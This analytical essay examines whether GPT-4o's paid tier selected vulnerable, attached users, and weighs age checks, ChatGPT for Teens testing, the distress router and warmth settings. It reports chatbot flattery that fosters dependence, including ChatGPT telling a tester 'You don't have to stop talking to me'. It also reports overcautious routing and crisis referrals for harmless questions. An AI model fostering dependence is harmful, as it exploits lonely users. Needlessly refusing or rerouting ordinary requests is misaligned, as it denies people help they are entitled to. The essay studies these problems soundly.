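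Many people who use chatbots for their mental health have little money, which supports the idea that a fee screens some of them out. In *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, Diel, Weber and colleagues (2026) asked 812 patients at a German psychotherapy clinic whether they had consulted a chatbot about their mental health, and 30% had. Among the users who gave their employment status, 21% were unemployed and 20% were in education, compared with 14% and 6% of non-users. The study did not examine payment, but a subscription of $20 a month would probably put off some of these unemployed people and students. That could protect them, but it could also harm them if the free alternative is worse or they have nobody else to talk to.

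Attachment is also different from vulnerability. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes a survey of 123 Replika users in which people who felt closer to their companion showed more signs of dependence, including withdrawal symptoms. But *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large study of Japanese adults in which the link between using an AI companion and greater well-being was strongest among the loneliest. If that link is causal, a paywall that selects lonely people may select both those who benefit most and those most at risk, and the two groups may overlap.

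GPT-4o's last subscribers were probably more attached to chatbots than ChatGPT's users in general. It is much less clear that they were more likely to become suicidal or psychotic, and nothing published allows even a rough estimate of the difference in risk.

### Data that would settle it

OpenAI could answer most of this from records it already has. Phang and colleagues used software to analyze more than 3 million conversations without anyone reading them, and linked the results to individual accounts and those accounts to survey answers. Adding each person's plan and chosen model would take little extra work.

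The most useful comparison would use records from before the paywall. Until 7 August 2025, GPT-4o was the default for both free and paying users. OpenAI could divide everyone who used it that spring into those who later paid and chose GPT-4o, those who paid and used GPT-5, and those who stayed on the free plan. It could publish how many people in each group had shown signs of suicidal planning, psychosis or mania, or heightened attachment before August. The paid GPT-4o tier could not have caused any difference between the groups, because it did not yet exist. Comparing the same people in January 2026 would show whether those who chose GPT-4o had since fared better or worse than similar people who did not.

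A few details would decide whether the figures meant anything:

- The software should judge only what users write. GPT-4o is more affectionate than GPT-5, so counting the chatbot's replies would make its users look more attached than they are.
- OpenAI should adjust for how much each person writes. Someone who sends 1,000 messages has more chances to set off a false alarm than someone who sends 10, and Phang and colleagues acknowledge this problem with long conversations.
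- The definition of dependence should be strict. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a survey in which 76% of 1,000 users showed light to moderate dependence. If three quarters of all users count as dependent, no gate can raise their share by much.

To find out whether a paid plan itself causes harm, OpenAI could offer a discount to a randomly chosen group of free users. More of them would subscribe than in a group without the discount, and only chance would determine who was in each group. If the discounted group then became lonelier on average than the other group, the plan would be the cause. Researchers would need the participants' consent, and Phang and colleagues write that users should opt in to experiments on emotional well-being.

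OpenAI should have enough users to tell whether GPT-4o's subscribers are more vulnerable than others. It estimates that 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning in a given week, which would be about 750 people in a group of 500,000. If GPT-4o's subscribers were five times as likely to show these signs, there would be about 3,750. OpenAI would almost certainly notice a difference that large, and it may well have checked already.

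### What attachment is worth to the seller

Once a company earns money from attached users, making them less attached costs it money. Suppose 500,000 people pay $20 a month mainly for a riskier version, which brings in $120 million a year. If the company made the model flatter people less and a fifth of these users cancelled as a result, it would lose $24 million a year. Its accounts would show the cancellations within a month but would never show the breakdowns the change prevented.

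Gambling companies can depend heavily on a small share of their customers. At one British company in the Gambling Commission's figures, the 2% of customers classed as VIPs supplied 83% of deposits. *The Dependence of Online Gambling Businesses on High-Spending Customers* warns that spending limits could threaten the survival of such companies. But regulation can reduce this dependence. After Britain tightened its rules in 2020, the number of VIP customers fell by about 90%, and by 2024 VIP schemes brought in about 3% of revenue at the 12 companies that supplied figures, according to the Gambling Commission's *High Value Customer and VIP Scheme Monitoring* (2025).

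OpenAI's incentive is weaker than a casino's. In the Finnish survey, the average problem gambler spent about eight times as much as the average gambler without a problem. An infatuated ChatGPT subscriber pays the same flat fee as someone who uses it for spreadsheets, and so brings in more money only by staying subscribed longer. At $20 a month, a spreadsheet user who leaves after 10 months brings in $200, and an infatuated user who leaves after 30 brings in $600.

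The incentive is stronger for companion apps, which can charge an attached user repeatedly. Yao and colleagues describe Chinese apps that sell premium dialogue, voices, custom characters and exclusive content on top of subscriptions. They also found that attachment correlated strongly (0.72) with people's intention to keep using an app. A company that sold such extras on a riskier tier would have much the same incentive as a casino to keep dependent users spending.

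OpenAI seems to have put GPT-4o behind a paywall in response to the backlash over its removal, and there is no good evidence that it did so to exploit anyone. Windows Central's *OpenAI pulling GPT-4o from ChatGPT felt like a free hit* suggested in August 2025 that removing the model might have been a strategy to sell subscriptions. But OpenAI had taken GPT-4o away from subscribers too, which makes that explanation less likely. Turley said the company had wanted to spare people from choosing between models.

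An incentive can shape a product even if no one intends it to, though. OpenAI's researchers trained updates to GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of answers, To Vima reported. If a company trained a riskier version on its users' choices, the next update would be partly fitted to the tastes of vulnerable people, who make up a third of the users in the invented example. That update might well retain them better.

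The obvious reply is that too few people used GPT-4o to drive OpenAI's decisions. By January 2026, only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose it each day, and OpenAI withdrew the model and accepted the cancellations. Even $120 million a year is little to a company that, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, has raised $122 billion in a single funding round. If OpenAI had depended on these subscribers, it would presumably have kept the model.

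That reply is strong for GPT-4o's last months. It is weaker for August 2025, when OpenAI reversed its decision within days even though Altman thought very few users were that attached. Nobody outside the company knows how many subscribers threatened to leave, or whether OpenAI was more worried about revenue or its reputation.

The reply also overlooks how product tests let a small group affect what a company builds, even when nobody there has that group in mind. Suppose a change to the default model makes 1% of users come back every day instead of every other day and has no effect on anyone else. The share of users who visit on a given day rises by half a percentage point, or 4 million more visits a day for 800 million users. The engineers who see that result may not know that it comes from a small group of people becoming attached. OpenAI's managers relied on a result of this kind when they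 released the April 2025 update.

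## Can access be limited to people the model will not harm?

If a company could tell which people a riskier version would harm, it could keep them on the default version and let everyone else choose. It would need an observable sign of risk. OpenAI has used apparent age and signs of distress in what people write. A company could also ask users about their mental health.

### OpenAI's adult mode

In October 2025 Altman promised that ChatGPT would write erotica for verified adults from December, but OpenAI later moved the launch to early 2026. In January it briefed its advisory council on wellbeing. The members objected unanimously, although OpenAI had already told them it would go ahead, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. They argued that AI erotica could make users emotionally dependent and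 that minors would find ways to access it. One member warned of a "sexy suicide coach", citing users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT.

OpenAI's age-detection system at times classified about 12% of minors as adults. About 100 million under-18s used ChatGPT each week, so a 12% error rate would let about 12 million of them through. Most might never look for erotica, but if one in 20 did, that would be 600,000 children.

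In early March OpenAI postponed the launch indefinitely. It told the Financial Times that it wanted long-term research on explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Besides the problems with age detection, models trained on sexual material produced illegal scenarios that engineers struggled to filter out, and some investors saw little money in the idea. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported in September that the mode still had no launch date, and OpenAI does not appear to have set one by early December.

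Even a perfect age check would have addressed only half of the council's objection. It would keep out a curious 15-year-old but not a lonely adult who might become dependent. It would not have excluded Austin Gordon, who was 40.

### How age checks work

According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the company first uses a model to estimate whether an account belongs to someone under 18. The model uses the age the user gave, how long the account has existed, when the user is active and how they use the account. It may also consider the general topics they discuss. If the estimate is uncertain, OpenAI applies its protections for teenagers.

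An adult whom the system mistakes for a teenager can prove their age through Persona, an outside company that asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says Persona deletes these within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an estimated age.

A stricter system lets fewer minors through but misclassifies more adults. OpenAI has not published the share of adults who are misclassified. If ChatGPT had 900 million adult users and the system flagged 5% of them as minors, 45 million adults would have to show their face or ID to a third party or accept a chatbot meant for teenagers.

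The privacy risk depends partly on who runs the check. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache* (2025) argues that public scrutiny gives OpenAI good reasons to protect data from these checks, while smaller companies may be tempted to use it for advertising. Biometric Update complains that OpenAI calls its selfie check "fast" and "simple" without plainly labelling it as biometric. OpenAI suggests that users who don't want it to predict their age verify with Persona instead, but that is also intrusive.

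A riskier tier could avoid much of this trouble, because the company could require proof of age from the much smaller number of people who applied instead of guessing the ages of a billion. Children would get in only by fooling the check or borrowing an adult's account. However, the check would create a record linking a named person to a product they might not want others to know they use.

### Testing ChatGPT for Teens

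On 18 August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of restrictions and features for users who say they are 13 to 17 or who OpenAI predicts are under 18. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens*, reports that enrolment is automatic and that the chatbot should not call itself a friend.

The best outside evidence on enforcement is Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*, which the American children's charity published in October. Its testers ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after. They posed as young adolescents for seven days on several accounts registered to 19-year-olds, sending about 1,000 prompts in over 160 chats. They mentioned puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, and eventually said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the stated age but never turned on the teenage protections or asked for proof of age.

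A week of use on a few accounts isn't enough to estimate an error rate, and OpenAI's system may need a longer history, since account age is one of its signals. But a plain statement of age is about the best evidence a user can give without showing ID. The model that writes the replies had detected the stated age, but whatever decides which protections apply evidently did not act on it.

The tests also show that payment does little to keep children out. Some of the accounts were registered to 13-year-olds and were on ChatGPT Plus, the $20 plan that once included GPT-4o.

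Some protections worked. ChatGPT refused all the romantic and sexual role-play the testers requested. Others were easy to get round. For example, a teenager could escape the "quiet hours" a parent had set by changing the time zone on their device.

Alerts to parents were less reliable. The testers linked more than a dozen new teenage accounts to parent accounts and talked explicitly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour. No parent account received an alert. OpenAI said accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, but Common Sense Media says some had been linked that long. In separate tests lasting weeks, 792 prompts that psychiatrists had judged serious enough to need a crisis referral led to four alerts, one of which arrived three days after the first such prompt.

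OpenAI presumably set a high bar because a false alarm to a parent can do real damage, especially if the parent is abusive. If so, the alerts reflect a choice to miss more real cases in order to send fewer false alarms, as well as a technical failure.

ChatGPT also made both kinds of error. On 13-year-olds' accounts, it suggested a hotline, a professional or some other medical help in 74% of the cases where psychiatrists thought it should, down from 77% before the teenage mode launched. It also suggested such help for 27 of 30 questions about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, none of which needed it. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds of testing, so the teenage mode may not have caused the decline.

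In *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told Dupré (2026) that the new version wasn't behaving very differently from the old one and that parents would have no way of knowing. An age gate that fails unnoticed could be worse than no age gate if it leads parents to supervise less.

### Detecting distress in adults

For adults, OpenAI relies on the router, which evaluates each message in the context of the conversation. The router initially sent sensitive messages to reasoning models because, in the company's tests, those models followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate.

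When OpenAI announced the router, it gave "signs of acute distress" as an example of what would trigger a switch. Turley later described the trigger as "sensitive and emotional topics", which The Decoder noted covers far more conversations.

Recall and precision measure how well such a detector works. Recall is the share of conversations involving real risk that it catches, and precision is the share of conversations it flags that involve real risk. OpenAI has published neither figure for the router.

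OpenAI has instead reported on the quality of replies, estimating in October 2025 that its latest update had reduced unsatisfactory replies in real conversations by 65% for suicide and self-harm and by about 80% for emotional reliance. These figures are useful evidence about how well the model that takes over replies, but not about how often the router switches to it. If OpenAI found those conversations with its own detectors, the estimate would leave out any that the detectors missed.

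### Why users objected

Subscribers complained that they could not turn the router off and often could not tell when it had switched models. One, quoted in Nield's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, wrote that adults should choose a model to suit their own "risk tolerance" and called the model menu "UI theater". Another, in the forum thread *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, objected that they could not lock a chat to GPT-4o despite paying for it.

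The complaints continued when OpenAI invited questions on Reddit about GPT-5.1, the successor to GPT-5. The thread drew more than 1,200 comments, most sharply critical, according to The Decoder. Commenters said the router had reacted to complaints about work, harmless romantic language and violence in a game of Dungeons & Dragons. One accused OpenAI of "discriminating against mentally ill & neurodivergent users" who were safe and only wanted to vent. The Decoder notes that people on that forum are much more engaged than typical users, so the thread can't show how common these errors were.

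The accusation of discrimination has some basis, because even if the router treats every message alike, it would interrupt people who use ChatGPT to manage their feelings far more often than people who use it for recipes. Suppose it needlessly switches models for one in 1,000 harmless emotional messages. The chance of at least one needless switch in a week would be about 1% for someone who sends 10 such messages and about 26% for someone who sends 300.

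OpenAI could address the complaint about secrecy by labelling every reply that was switched to another model. Some replies around the time of the Reddit thread did carry a note naming the other model. Letting users turn off the switching is harder to justify, because someone in a crisis could turn it off too.

### What a good detector would get wrong

Suppose a million people use a chatbot and 0.15% of them, or 1,500, are at risk in a given week, which is OpenAI's estimate for signs of suicidal planning. If a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it flags 1,350 people at risk and misses 150. It also flags 9,985 people who are not at risk, so only about 12% of those flagged are at risk.

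The first row of the table gives this result. The second shows a more cautious detector, which catches 60% of those at risk and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. The third applies the original detector to a million users of a riskier tier where, because of the selection effect, five times as many people are at risk.

| Case | People flagged | Share of them at risk | At-risk people missed |
|---|---|---|---|
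| Original detector | 11,335 | 12% | 150 |
| More cautious detector | 1,898 | 47% | 600 |
| Original detector, riskier tier | 16,675 | 40% | 750 |

Whether 12% is good enough depends on what the company does with the people it flags. If it only changes which model writes the next reply, nearly 10,000 wrongly flagged people get a slightly less warm answer so that 1,350 others get a safer one, which seems a fair trade. If it removed everyone it flagged from the riskier tier, it would remove about seven people wrongly for every one it removed correctly.

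A second check would help before any serious step. Suppose the company asked flagged users a direct question, such as whether they were safe, and a trained person read the answers. If this confirmed 90% of the true cases and 10% of the false ones, 1,215 people at risk and about 1,000 others would remain, and the share at risk would rise to 55%. It would also drop 135 people who really were at risk. (ChatGPT for Teens has moved the other way. Common Sense Media found that nearly every reply to a serious prompt contained a question before the launch, but only 13% did afterwards.)

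A detector also finds people who already show distress, who may not be the people the model will harm. It may recognise a suicidal message, but a user who is slowly coming to believe they have made a great discovery may sound cheerful for weeks. Moore and colleagues' results suggest that some of GPT-4o's failures become more common with long histories, so a router that waits for obvious distress may intervene too late.

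### Asking about mental health

A company could ask applicants for a riskier tier whether they have ever had a psychotic episode, bipolar disorder or suicidal thoughts, and refuse those who answer yes. This is a worse way to limit access than guessing from their messages, though it looks more direct.

Anyone who badly wants the model can lie when screened, and someone in a manic episode may answer honestly that they feel better than ever. Users can also take back what they have disclosed. After describing three days without sleep and hearing voices, one of Common Sense Media's testers wrote that they had been joking and asked ChatGPT to forget it. ChatGPT replied that it had removed the disclosures from its memory, but recommended speaking to an adult.

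Honest answers would not identify the right people either. Few of those who reported their own experiences to the Human Line Project mentioned a psychotic disorder, so a question about psychosis would have missed most of them. A question about any diagnosis would identify more of them but exclude many people unnecessarily. Suppose a million people apply, 250,000 of them would answer yes, and the riskier version seriously harms 16 in every 100,000 users a year, the higher of the rough estimates given earlier. Without screening, 160 applicants would be harmed each year. If 55% of them had a diagnosis, as in the Human Line reports, the company would turn away 250,000 people to protect 88, or about 2,800 for each serious harm prevented, and would still admit the other 72.

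Duchesne and Xu's survey suggests that refusing everyone with a diagnosis might exclude many of the people who would benefit most. It would also treat the group's average risk as if it applied to each member. The Americans with Disabilities Act requires businesses to base safety requirements on actual risks, not stereotypes, but courts disagree about whether the Act covers companies that operate only online.

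The answers would also form a list of people with psychiatric histories who wanted an emotionally engaging chatbot. HIPAA, the main American health-privacy law, covers doctors, hospitals and insurers, but generally would not cover a chatbot's sign-up form. Hackers could steal the list, and a court could order the company to turn it over, as a judge ordered OpenAI to do with an alleged stalker's chat logs.

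The company could make better use of the same questions by showing them without collecting the answers. It could list what seems to raise the risk, say how uncertain the evidence is, and suggest that anyone who recognises themselves in the list stay with the default model. This would not help people who are unaware of their condition, but it would help some of the others without excluding anyone or creating a record.

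### Making the safer model warmer

A company that can't identify the people at risk can instead try to give all users what people liked about the riskier version. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, it cited the warmth and enthusiasm controls in its newer models. Those models also let users choose a base style such as "Friendly", and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list a setting for emoji. In January 2026 the company also made GPT-5.2's default manner more conversational.

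This avoids the errors in the table, because nobody has to prove their age or sanity. It also reaches the 150 people the detector would have missed.

Users in general moved to GPT-5.2, but that is weak evidence of whether the people who had loved GPT-4o were satisfied. OpenAI has not published how many former GPT-4o users tried the new settings or liked the result.

The committed users were not satisfied. OpenAI had presented GPT-5.1 as warmer and easier to personalise, yet many people in the Reddit thread asked for GPT-4o back. Some called the newer models "neurotic" or compared them to a therapist trying too hard to keep a distance. Duchesne and Xu's survey the following month found similar dissatisfaction among disabled users. Both groups were self-selected, but they were also the people the controls most needed to satisfy.

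A warmth setting can't restore a particular companion, and the router may also have undermined the setting's effect. A user who sets ChatGPT to "Friendly" and then gets a cautious reply to a complaint about work may blame the new model's personality for caution that came from a safety rule.

A warmer version of a safer model may not be as safe. Common Sense Media points out that teenagers can also turn up the warmth and enthusiasm, though its testers did not try those settings. Even without them, when a tester wrote that their friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me." OpenAI should therefore test its models at their warmest setting for flattery, missed crises and emotional reliance, and publish the results alongside those for the default.

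Before removing GPT-4o, OpenAI could also have tested how good a substitute the warmer GPT-5.2 was by asking volunteers to talk to both models for a few weeks without knowing which was which. Those who liked GPT-5.2 just as much could have switched without losing much, and the rest would have shown OpenAI what it had failed to reproduce.
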